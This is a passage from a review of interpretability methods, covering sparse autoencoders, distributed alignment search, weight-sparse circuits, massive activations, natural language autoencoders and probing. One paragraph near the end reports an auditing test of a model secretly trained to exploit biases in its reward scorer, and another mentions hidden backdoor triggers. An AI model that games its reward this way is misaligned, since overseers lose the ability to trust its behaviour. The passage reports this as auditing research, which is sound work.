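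Low reuse of features across examples need not count against a basis, as the task with sentences like the one about John and Mary shows. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top features reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. A basis with a separate unit for every name would therefore show low reuse on this task even if it described the model perfectly.

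## Can a basis be trained to contain the features the network uses?

Neurons come with the network, and an ordinary SAE is trained to find directions that reconstruct the activations with few features active. Neither basis is chosen for its effect on the output, so an SAE's dictionary can include a direction along which the activations vary a lot even if the later layers don't use it. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) object that such an SAE may learn more about the structure of the data than about the network's computation.

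In the earlier two-neuron example, with feature A along (1, 1) and feature B along (1, −1), removing B from the activation (3, 1) did not change the output. But a reconstruction without B has a squared error of 2, so training an ordinary SAE to reduce reconstruction error pushes it toward learning B.

Choosing features by their effect after training can discard B, but it can't add a direction the dictionary lacks. Several methods therefore use the output, or the layers leading to it, to find the directions.

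### End-to-end SAEs

Braun and colleagues kept the ReLU encoder, the decoder and the sparsity penalty of an ordinary SAE, but replaced the reconstruction error:

loss = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖z‖₁

Here y is the model's probabilities for the next token, and ŷ is its probabilities when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. The number φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Training changes only the SAE, not the model's weights.

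An SAE trained this way might reach the right output by a route that the model doesn't normally use. A second version therefore adds the squared error at each later layer,

β/(L − l) × Σ‖âₖ − aₖ‖², summed over the layers k = l + 1 to L − 1,

where l is the layer with the SAE, L is the number of layers, β is a chosen weight, and âₖ and aₖ are the activations of layer k with and without the SAE. The sum leaves out layer l itself, so the SAE can still drop a direction that has no effect further on.

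The table compares three SAEs on the sixth layer of GPT-2 that did similar damage to the model's predictions.

| SAE | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, also matching later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With the same number of active features, both new versions raised the loss by less than 45% as much as the ordinary SAE did. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the ordinary SAE more data or a larger dictionary did not noticeably close the gap. The size of the gap suggests that an ordinary SAE uses much of its capacity on things that hardly affect the model's predictions, although some advantage was expected because the new versions were trained on the output.

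In the plain end-to-end version, activations in later layers were much further from the originals, and the features differed greatly from one random seed to the next. Many different dictionaries can evidently produce nearly the same output, so matching the output does not identify the features the model uses. The version that also matched later layers was much better in both respects.

To check whether people could still understand the features, Braun and colleagues compared explanation scores for about 200 features from each SAE. They based each description on five of the feature's strongest examples and tested it on 20 strong examples. When the SAEs had similar numbers of active features, those trained to match later layers scored no differently from ordinary ones. When the SAEs worsened the network's predictions by similar amounts, those trained to match later layers scored higher in two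 of the three layers tested. But the test used only strong examples, so it would not detect descriptions that are too narrow.

### Letting the output choose the layer

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, use the output to choose which activations to describe. For each token, they score every candidate layer by gradient times input,

sₗ = hₗ · ∂log p/∂hₗ,

where p is the probability of the next token. After rescaling the scores, they pick the highest-scoring layer for that token. They then train a TopK SAE on the chosen activations with an ordinary reconstruction loss, so the output selects the training data but does not appear in the loss itself.

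With 64 active features on Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction lowered the prediction loss by 0.20, while an ordinary TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. Zeng and colleagues traced the improvement to the part of the activation that the SAE discards, which has little to do with the prediction. Adding back the part at right angles to the gradient raised the loss by 0.33.

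A reconstruction that improves a model's predictions does not necessarily explain the model better. If a model gives the right word a probability of 50% and the altered model gives it 80%, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22, but the altered model no longer behaves like the original. The KL divergence from the original model was 495 for ScopeSAE and 109 for the TopK SAE. When Zeng and colleagues retrained the decoder to stay closer to the original, the divergence fell to 98 and the improvement in prediction disappeared. They regard the high divergence as a harmless result of sharper predictions. But a reconstruction that corrects some of the model's mistakes is a drawback for someone who wants to know why the model makes them.

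ScopeSAE's features were somewhat clearer. GPT-4o rated their coherence 4.44 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.15 for TopK's. Steering with them was also more predictable. Amplifying features associated with helpful answers improved the response in 62.5% of comparisons, while suppressing them improved it in only 35%. For TopK, the figures were 26% and 34%.

### Dropping what the next layer ignores

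Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, look for directions that matter to the next layer and affect as few of its features as possible. Working backwards from the last layer, their method finds each layer's principal components, drops those with almost no variance and rescales the rest to have equal variance. It then collects the gradients of the next layer's features with respect to the current layer over many inputs, and applies a singular value decomposition to them. This gives perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly the next layer responds to them, and the method drops those with almost no effect.

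In the two-neuron example, principal component analysis could not identify A and B when they varied independently and by equal amounts. But if the next layer computes the sum of the two neurons, the gradient is (1, 1) for every input. The decomposition then returns the directions of both A and B, but B's singular value is zero, so the method keeps A and discards B.

The method worked best on small networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. In every layer and for all five seeds, it needed fewer connections between features to preserve accuracy than principal components did. One direction near the output separated animals from vehicles almost as well as the whole network did, whereas principal components spread this distinction over several directions. The network used this direction, since accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6% when Bushnaq and colleagues set it to its average value for the correct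 category.

On networks trained to add numbers modulo 113, the new basis contained fewer directions that later layers did not use. But for four of the five seeds, its features were no more likely to represent a single frequency, the natural unit of the algorithm that such networks learn. On GPT-2, the new basis brought no substantial gain. Its first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, and the others were about as hard to interpret as principal components.

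This basis can't have more directions than the layer has dimensions, so it can't separate features in superposition. That may explain why it failed on language models. Removing irrelevant directions did not make the remaining ones nameable.

### Starting from a name

In distributed alignment search, Geiger and colleagues start with a named variable from an algorithm that the researcher writes down as a possible explanation of the network. The algorithm might, for instance, first work out whether two objects are the same. The method then searches for directions in the network where swapping values between inputs has the same effect as swapping the variable's value in the algorithm.

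For a single direction u of length 1, the swap is

h′ = h_base + [(h_source − h_base) · u] u.

This swap gives the base input the source input's value along u and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. The score is the share of input pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer after the swap is made in both. Gradient descent adjusts the directions while the network stays fixed.

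In the AND network described earlier, the hidden units hold the two inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees. The search for the variable "first input" uses all 16 pairs of a base and a source. After the swap, the output should be true only if the source's first input and the base's second input are both true.

| Angle of u from the first hidden unit | Correct pairs |
|---|---|
| No swap | 12 of 16 |
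| 0° (the first hidden unit) | 15 of 16 |
| 20° | 16 of 16 |
| 45° | 12 of 16 |
| 90° (the second hidden unit) | 11 of 16 |

The only failure at 0° is the swap from (1, 1) into (0, 1). At 45°, u is the direction that determines the output, so the swap transfers the source's whole answer. Every angle between about 14° and 23° gives a perfect score, because the score depends only on whether the output is above or below zero. A perfect score therefore doesn't determine the direction exactly.

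Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, (w = x) = (y = z). In the first layer, they found directions for the two equalities that scored up to 100%, while the best groups of neurons they found by search scored 60%. They also searched within the direction for w = x and found no representation of which object w was, so the network apparently represented the equality itself.

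They also studied a version of BERT, an early language model, that had learned to judge whether one sentence implies another. Directions for "the first word entails the second", as "taxi" entails "car", scored 100% on the causal test. But these directions could be split almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The directions had passed the test under the name "entailment", although "the two words" described their contents better.

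### Can the search find something that isn't there?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that a swap along a learned direction can succeed through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. For example, suppose h₁ is 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, but later layers ignore it. Suppose also that h₂ is 0 on every real input, but later layers would pass any nonzero value on to the output. The network gets its information about whether the subject is singular or plural from elsewhere.

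Swapping along (1, 1)/√2 from a plural source, (1, 0), into a singular base, (0, 0), gives (0.5, 0.5) and raises the output by 0.5. Swapping h₁ alone, h₂ alone or both together doesn't change the output. The learned direction combines h₁, which distinguishes plural from singular but doesn't affect the output, with h₂, which can affect the output but doesn't distinguish them.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this notion of an illusion also covers correct explanations. Suppose that later layers read only the first neuron, the base contains one unit of feature B, (1, −1), and the source contains one unit of feature A, (1, 1). Swapping along A's direction gives (2, 0), which correctly represents both features together. If a researcher removes the part of A's direction that lies in the second neuron, which later layers ignore, the swap replaces a 1 with a 1 in the first neuron and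 nothing changes. A test that rejects any direction whose effect depends on an ignored part would therefore reject A's direction, even though it is correct.

The reply makes an illusion harder to diagnose, but the first example remains possible. In that example, comparing the swap along one direction with a swap of the whole activation would expose the illusion. Liu and Chen's experiments with hidden pathways suggest that, in larger networks, detection is harder when the combination of values is unusual but every neuron stays within its normal range.

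A separate objection is that the search may transform the activations too freely. Geiger and colleagues used rotations in practice, but their definition allows any invertible function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted function can match any network to any algorithm. Such a function can act as a lookup table. It assigns each activation the values that the algorithm's variables should have, and after a swap it returns an activation that produces the desired answer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues reached a perfect score with randomly weighted language models on the task with sentences like the one about John and Mary.

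Restricting the search to rotations removes most, but not all, of this freedom. Geiger and colleagues applied their method to random networks that performed at chance. It could not raise the score in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was much larger than the 16-dimensional input. A trained network's score therefore needs to be compared with that of a random network of the same size. The method also assumes that the network stores its variables along straight directions, which a high score alone cannot establish.

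### Training the network to suit the neurons

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed the network instead of the basis. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. With so few connections, the network can't easily spread a concept over many neurons, so training favours neurons that represent a concept by themselves.

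The models learned to predict Python code. On 20 simple tasks, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with similar prediction loss. A circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark needed only nine connections. In that circuit, one neuron detected an opening quotation mark, another was positive for double quotes and negative for single ones, and an attention head copied the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

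Another circuit estimated how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is much better evidence for a circuit than a tidy diagram is.

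Not all the nodes have a single meaning, especially in complex tasks, and the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between their activations. In results they call preliminary, changing the quotation-mark feature in the sparse model changed the dense model's choice of quotation mark. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the idea from neurons to single weights, and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, unlike in dense models.

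In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) also found smaller circuits in sparse models, but questioned whether they showed what the models were doing. A pruning algorithm finds these circuits by searching for a small set of nodes that performs a task well. Drori used the algorithm to look for a circuit that does a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. It found one with over 95% accuracy and only about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun.

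In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori pruned it on sentences where the two names had opposite genders. Many of the resulting circuits chose the opposite of the second name's gender, so they failed when both names had the same gender, while the full model got 81% of those sentences right. Drori attributes these failures to the pruning, not the sparse training, and adds that replacing nodes with zero instead of their average, as Gao and colleagues did, may have made the circuits less faithful.

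### Does one dictionary suit every circuit?

All of the dictionary methods above assume that the features in a layer add up to its activation. Bushnaq argues in *The features a model thinks in do not need to form a basis* that they need not. Different circuits in the next layer may read the same activation in different ways, and there is no obvious reason for them all to use the same set of directions.

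Suppose that "cute" has the direction (1, 0), "furry" has the direction (0, 1), and a bunny is (0.8, 0.6). One circuit reads the bunny direction to look up facts about bunnies, and gets 1. Another reads "cute" and gets 0.8, and a third reads "furry" and gets 0.6. All three are variables that the network uses. But adding them up as a dictionary would gives

1 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1) = (1.6, 1.2),

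which is twice the activation. Halving all the coefficients rebuilds the activation correctly, but then none of them equals the value that a circuit reads.

The researcher could keep only the animals or only the attributes, but either choice makes some circuits simple and others unreadable. Bushnaq's example has 1,000 animals in a space of 50 attributes. A circuit that reads "size" has small connections to all 1,000 entries in a dictionary of animals, and a circuit that stores a fact about elephants has connections to all 50 entries in a dictionary of attributes.

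Some readers objected that the attributes are the real units, since an elephant is only a combination of them. Bushnaq replied that one could say the same of neurons, and that describing everything in the most basic units does not make the circuits intelligible. The example is hypothetical, and Bushnaq describes the claim that such cases are common as a guess. If they are common, a better-trained SAE would not solve the problem, because no set of coefficients that adds up to the activation could match everything the circuits read.

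### Dividing up the weights

Bushnaq's suggestion is to divide the network's weights into simple parts first, and then see which directions each part reads and writes. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, do this by approximating every weight matrix as a sum

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ.

Each part, or subcomponent, reads the activation along V_c and writes the result along U_c. The parts must add up to the weights, but the directions they read do not have to add up to the activation. One part can read "cute" and another can read "bunny".

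A separate network estimates an importance g between 0 and 1 for each part on each token. Training keeps the importances low while requiring the output to stay the same when every part is scaled by a multiplier between its g and 1. A part with an importance of 1 is therefore always kept in full, while a part with an importance of 0 can be scaled by anything from 0 to 1. Some multipliers are random, and an adversary chooses others to change the output as much as possible.

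This is stricter than removing all the unimportant parts at once. In the earlier example of y = a + b − c, with all three equal to 1, b and c cancel, so removing both leaves y at 1 and makes them look unnecessary. Removing only b lowers y to 0, which shows that b matters. A reply under Drori's post suggests that such cancellations may explain some of the misleading circuits there.

The requirement should also discourage feature splitting. If the method replaced one general part with many specialised ones, the adversary could switch them all on together and spoil the output. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available parts eightfold in a language model with 67 million parameters, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The transcoders they tested, by contrast, used more features as their dictionaries grew.

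The main decomposition used about 205 parts per token out of nearly 10,000. Some had clear roles, such as responding to "it" or to conjunctions like "and" and "but". Bushnaq and colleagues compared clarity by having a language model find the one example in a set that did not activate a given part. When they ignored very small importances, the parts scored about as well as features of ordinary transcoders and better than those of transcoders trained end-to-end. This is a reason to be cautious about Braun and colleagues' finding that end-to-end training does not reduce interpretability.

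Keeping only the parts with nonzero importance raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. When each method was trained in its usual way, the decomposition preserved predictions better than transcoders for a given number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when the training objectives matched.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one part that responded to the start of emoticons, to make the model complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, but they had picked an easy case. A small set of additional weights trained on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects.

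The parts judged unimportant are not always safe to remove. When the adversary had 20 steps to find a damaging combination, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. With 160 steps it was 25, and with 320 it was 40. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is the right goal, because an adversary can also exploit random noise in parts that play almost no role. But they haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

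## Must a feature have a human name?

When researchers trace an output back to the units that matter most, they usually can't describe all of them. If every feature must have a name, the explanation has to leave out the units they can't describe, however much those units contribute to the output. For example, researchers left 234 neurons out of their account of the Dallas question. Having a name is therefore too strict a condition for including a feature, although names matter a great deal to anyone who has to act on the explanation.

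### Why researchers want names

Suppose an auditor finds that one direction in a bank's model strongly affects which loans the model recommends. The auditor can give the bank the direction as a list of numbers and show that removing it changes the recommendations. But the bank can't decide what to do until someone works out whether the direction represents income or ethnicity.

A researcher who names a feature also makes a prediction about it. Ronge and colleagues adopt a definition from Freiesleben, under which part of a network represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept and if manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the output. A researcher must name a concept before checking either condition. Ronge and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic researchers held a feature labeled "transit infrastructure" at five times its maximum activation.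 From the label, the researchers knew what sort of change to look for. The model had recommended walking to a nearby grocery store, but after the change it recommended walking across the bridge.

Even a wrong name can be useful, because it can be tested. "References to coffee" was a bad label for the feature that also responds to "coffin", but it was specific enough for that one word to show it was wrong. If the feature had only had a number, there would have been no description to check against its response to "coffin".

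Labels mislead when people stop treating them as hypotheses. Automatic labels contain no evidence about what a feature does to the output, and there are far too many for people to check, since the largest SAE in one Anthropic study had about 34 million features. Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic labelling and steering results, but found that the effect of steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, and that features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. They recommend that the field focus on reliably predicting and controlling the output instead of interpreting internal representations. The fragile steering is a better reason for this shift than the wrong labels, because more accurate labels would not fix it. Wrong labels alone don't justify the shift, since a researcher could correct the coffee label by testing more words.

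### What a label leaves out

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes reducing a neuron to words as "a lossy operation". The image network GoogLeNet has several neurons for floppy ears, which seem to differ in the length and droopiness of the ears and in what surrounds them. Labeling them all "floppy ear" loses those differences. Other patterns look familiar but have no name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. The article adds that a network may learn abstractions so alien that words can't describe them at all, and it recommends representing each neuron with typical images instead.

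A longer description would cover the ears and the water. The phrase about sun on rippling water is already a good description. Only an alien abstraction would be impossible to put into words, and the article gives no example of one. Images also have a drawback, since people who see the images that activate a neuron most strongly often can't predict its response to less extreme ones.

A familiar name can also make a feature seem better understood than it is. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) discusses the "sentiment neuron", a single activation that OpenAI researchers found in 2017. It correlated reasonably well with the sentiment of sentences in a standard data set, so the label had some basis. But researchers tend to look for human concepts in networks, and this label makes it easy for them to assume that the neuron matches human sentiment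 in cases nobody has tested.

Keeping only the features with obvious labels can leave a lot out. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an SAE on GPT-2's activations for sentences like the one about John and Mary, and picked out fifteen features that each responded to a particular person's name. Together they explained 31% of the variance in the activations, while the whole SAE explained 99.7%. The model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts after Munigety ablated all fifteen. An explanation built from these features would be easy to read but would omit most of the variance, and probably much of the mechanism. The other features may still be nameable, because Munigety selected for people's names and the rest may respond to places, objects or sentence structure.

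### Numbers that matter but stand for no concept

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a better example of an important feature without an ordinary name. In the middle layers of LLaMA2-7B, a typical activation has a magnitude of about 0.2, but up to four have magnitudes in the hundreds or thousands. These always appear in the same two coordinates, on the first token of the text and on the first full stop or line break.

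Sun and colleagues set these four values to zero at the layer where they first appear. Average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%, and the model's text predictions became useless. Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero did no harm. Replacing the four values with their averages over many texts also did no harm, and accuracy stayed almost exactly the same. The model depends on these values but hardly uses them to carry information about the particular text. Sun and colleagues compare them to the constant b in a linear layer, y = Wx + b.

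The damage varies widely between models. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) measured perplexity, which is 1 when a model predicts text perfectly and rises as its predictions get worse. The table gives some of their results on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
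| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would break. Large values are therefore not always important, but some models cannot work without these few numbers.

Part of the mechanism is that a model like LLaMA2-7B rescales its activation before each block to a fixed length, 64 for a vector with 4,096 coordinates. If two coordinates are 2,557 and −1,507 and the rest are around 0.2, the vector's length is about √(2,557² + 1,507²) = 2,968, so rescaling turns the two large values into 55 and −32, and 0.2 into 0.004. Almost everything else about the token is lost, so the following layers receive nearly the same vector whatever the text was. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that massive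 activations work as "implicit parameters" of the model. They also found that a different arrangement of the rescaling step suppresses these activations without making the model worse at predicting text. Language models in general therefore don't need them, though a model that has already learned to rely on them may.

The description "the first token, or the first full stop or line break" would predict almost perfectly when massive activations occur in LLaMA2-7B. It would earn a high explanation score, but it doesn't explain why removing them breaks the model. "A constant that later layers rely on" is more useful, though it describes a role in the computation rather than a concept in the text. A naming rule that allowed only concepts would exclude four numbers that the model can't work without. If the rule also allows roles, massive activations satisfy it, but only because researchers did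 the causal experiments first.

### Teaching a concept without naming it

Chess is a good place to look for concepts that people lack, because the best programs play better than any human. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations, so existing words can describe a good part of what it learned.

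Human concepts may fit some layers better than others. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but deeper layers only reached 50 to 65%. The researchers interpret this as a drift towards "alien representations". Alternatively, the deeper layers may discard facts about the position that the network no longer needs to choose a move.

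Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that were new to people. They compared AlphaZero's activations for lines of play it preferred with those for lines it rejected, and searched for a direction v such that

v · h_preferred ≥ v · h_rejected

for every pair, while keeping the sum of the absolute values in v as small as possible. They then applied two filters. A weaker version of AlphaZero had to be able to learn the concept from example positions, and the concept had to fit AlphaZero's own games better than human games.

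Four leading grandmasters, each of whom had won some kind of world championship title, tried puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves for those puzzles, and then tried new ones. Nobody gave them a name or a verbal explanation for any concept.

| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, and Schut and colleagues conclude in the 2025 journal version that such teaching is possible "at the highest human level". The evidence is thin, though, because each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles over the three stages. With so few puzzles, the smallest gain was just one more correct answer, and practice with unusual puzzles might explain some of the other gains. Because the concepts were filtered for teachability, we also can't tell from the study how many of AlphaZero's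 unfamiliar concepts people could learn.

Still, the result suggests that a feature can be useful to people before it has a name. The grandmasters could apparently use what they had learned, much as participants in the image experiments could recognise patterns they might not have been able to describe. But a player can choose the right move without explaining the concept to anyone, whereas an auditor has to be able to tell other people what the audit found.

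### New words for a network's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining words for such concepts. Calling the sentiment neuron's concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, would remind researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways they have yet to discover. They argue that long descriptions in existing words are a poor substitute for new words because they are hard to use and combine. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and could not easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse". They also acknowledge that a new word lets people refer to a concept without understanding it, and that people must learn from examples how to use the word.

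In the follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested how this might work with the language model Gemma-3-4B. They added a new word to the model's vocabulary and trained only the vector that represents it, using prompts such as "Give me a [new word] answer" paired with answers that had a certain property. Then they asked the model what the word meant and replaced the word in the prompt with the model's description. In the table, 0% is the model's usual behaviour and 100% matches the training examples.

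| Property of the answers | New word | Model's own description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Using the word "like" a lot | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven tested | 92% | 83% | 39% |

For most properties, a description in ordinary English worked nearly as well as the new word, which supports the objection that existing vocabulary is enough. But the researchers chose properties that people could already describe, so the experiment provides little evidence about concepts that are new to people, where a new word would be most useful.

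It also found that the model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median for another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 to 4. "Lack" therefore passes a causal test as a name for brevity, but a name also has to be clear to readers, and most people who read "lack" in an audit would misunderstand it.

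### Replacing the basis with a description

The methods so far choose a set of units and then look for words to describe each one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead describe a whole activation at once. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a few short paragraphs and then rebuilds the activation from the text alone. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

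1. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one word in a fixed prompt, and writes a description z.
2. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads z and produces an estimate ĥ.

Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², with every activation scaled to length 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. The quality of the reconstruction is

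variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation.

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstruction improved. To avoid this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on descriptions by Claude, which read the text leading up to each activation and guessed what a language model would be thinking about. They also penalised the verbaliser for moving far from its starting behaviour. After the first stage of training, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

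The two models might still have developed a private code that only looked like English. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

Many of the statements are false, however. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a chronicle that did not appear in the text. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about other details. More training did not make false claims less common. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims usually damaged the reconstruction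 more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy for checking individual claims. These checks cover only claims about the text, because researchers can compare those with the text itself but have no similar way to check claims about what the model suspected or planned.

The same Alignment Forum post shows that a higher reconstruction score doesn't mean a truer description. It compares two NLAs for the language model Qwen2.5-7B, one trained normally and one that started from deliberately false descriptions. The normal one explained 70% of the variance and the other 68%, though a language model judged only 7.6% of the first NLA's claims and 0.7% of the second's to be plausible. The scores were close probably partly because both NLAs usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the part of the description about the last word explained 67%. The NLA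 for Opus 4.6 was much larger and its claims were far more accurate, but it explained less of the variance, 61%.

### Does a written description count as a name?

NLAs have still been useful to auditors. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. Researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data.

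In another test, AI agents had to find out why a model behaved strangely. Its developers had secretly trained it to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. Agents with an NLA could find this cause without seeing the training data, but SAEs did not reliably help. The SAE had a feature for one symptom, adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the general idea of exploiting biases. An NLA can describe an idea in words even if the SAE has no feature for it.

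Even so, the naming criterion doesn't apply to an NLA, because the criterion is whether people can name the units of a basis, and an NLA has no units. Training keeps the description of every activation readable, so this readability is not evidence that the network's own variables have names. Researchers also can't tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence. They can edit a description and steer the model with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited text. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, in the description of a half-finished poem, the model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. This shows that the descriptions can be causally connected to the output, but it does not isolate a feature that someone could remove.

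Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as what triggers a hidden backdoor. An SAE feature that nobody can name still has an entry in the dictionary, so researchers can see that it exists and measure its effect. If an NLA's description leaves something out, the reader's only sign of the omission is the overall reconstruction error.

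## Must a feature affect the output?

A feature has to affect the output if the aim is to explain or change what a network does. A network can encode a concept without using it, and a feature that tracks such a concept does not explain the network's behaviour. But for monitoring a model or finding patterns in data, a feature may only need to detect something reliably.

### Information the network doesn't need

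Much of the evidence comes from probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as the tense of a sentence, from a network's activations. Researchers often took a probe's success as a sign that the network relied on the property.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this assumption on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still tell past from present tense in these networks 78 to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That was at most two percentage points lower than for networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

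Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors. When one network started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82% to 61%. These networks were far simpler than current language models, but the results show that a probe can succeed on a property the task doesn't require.

The encoded information can also be a tiny part of the activation. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that probes could decode phonetics from the top layers of a speech model, although phonetic features accounted for a negligible share of the variation in those layers.

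### Removing what a probe finds

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tried to erase properties from BERT's activations. They trained a linear probe, projected out the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they checked how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

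BERT's accuracy was 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, fine categories | 90% | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, broad categories | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94% | 94% |
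| End of a phrase | 83% | 94% | 94% |

Probes found phrase boundaries fairly well, but erasing the boundary information did not hurt the model's performance. Probe accuracy did not correlate with importance across the six properties, though six properties are too few to detect a correlation unless it is very strong.

The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the task. In this experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little when it predicts a hidden word.

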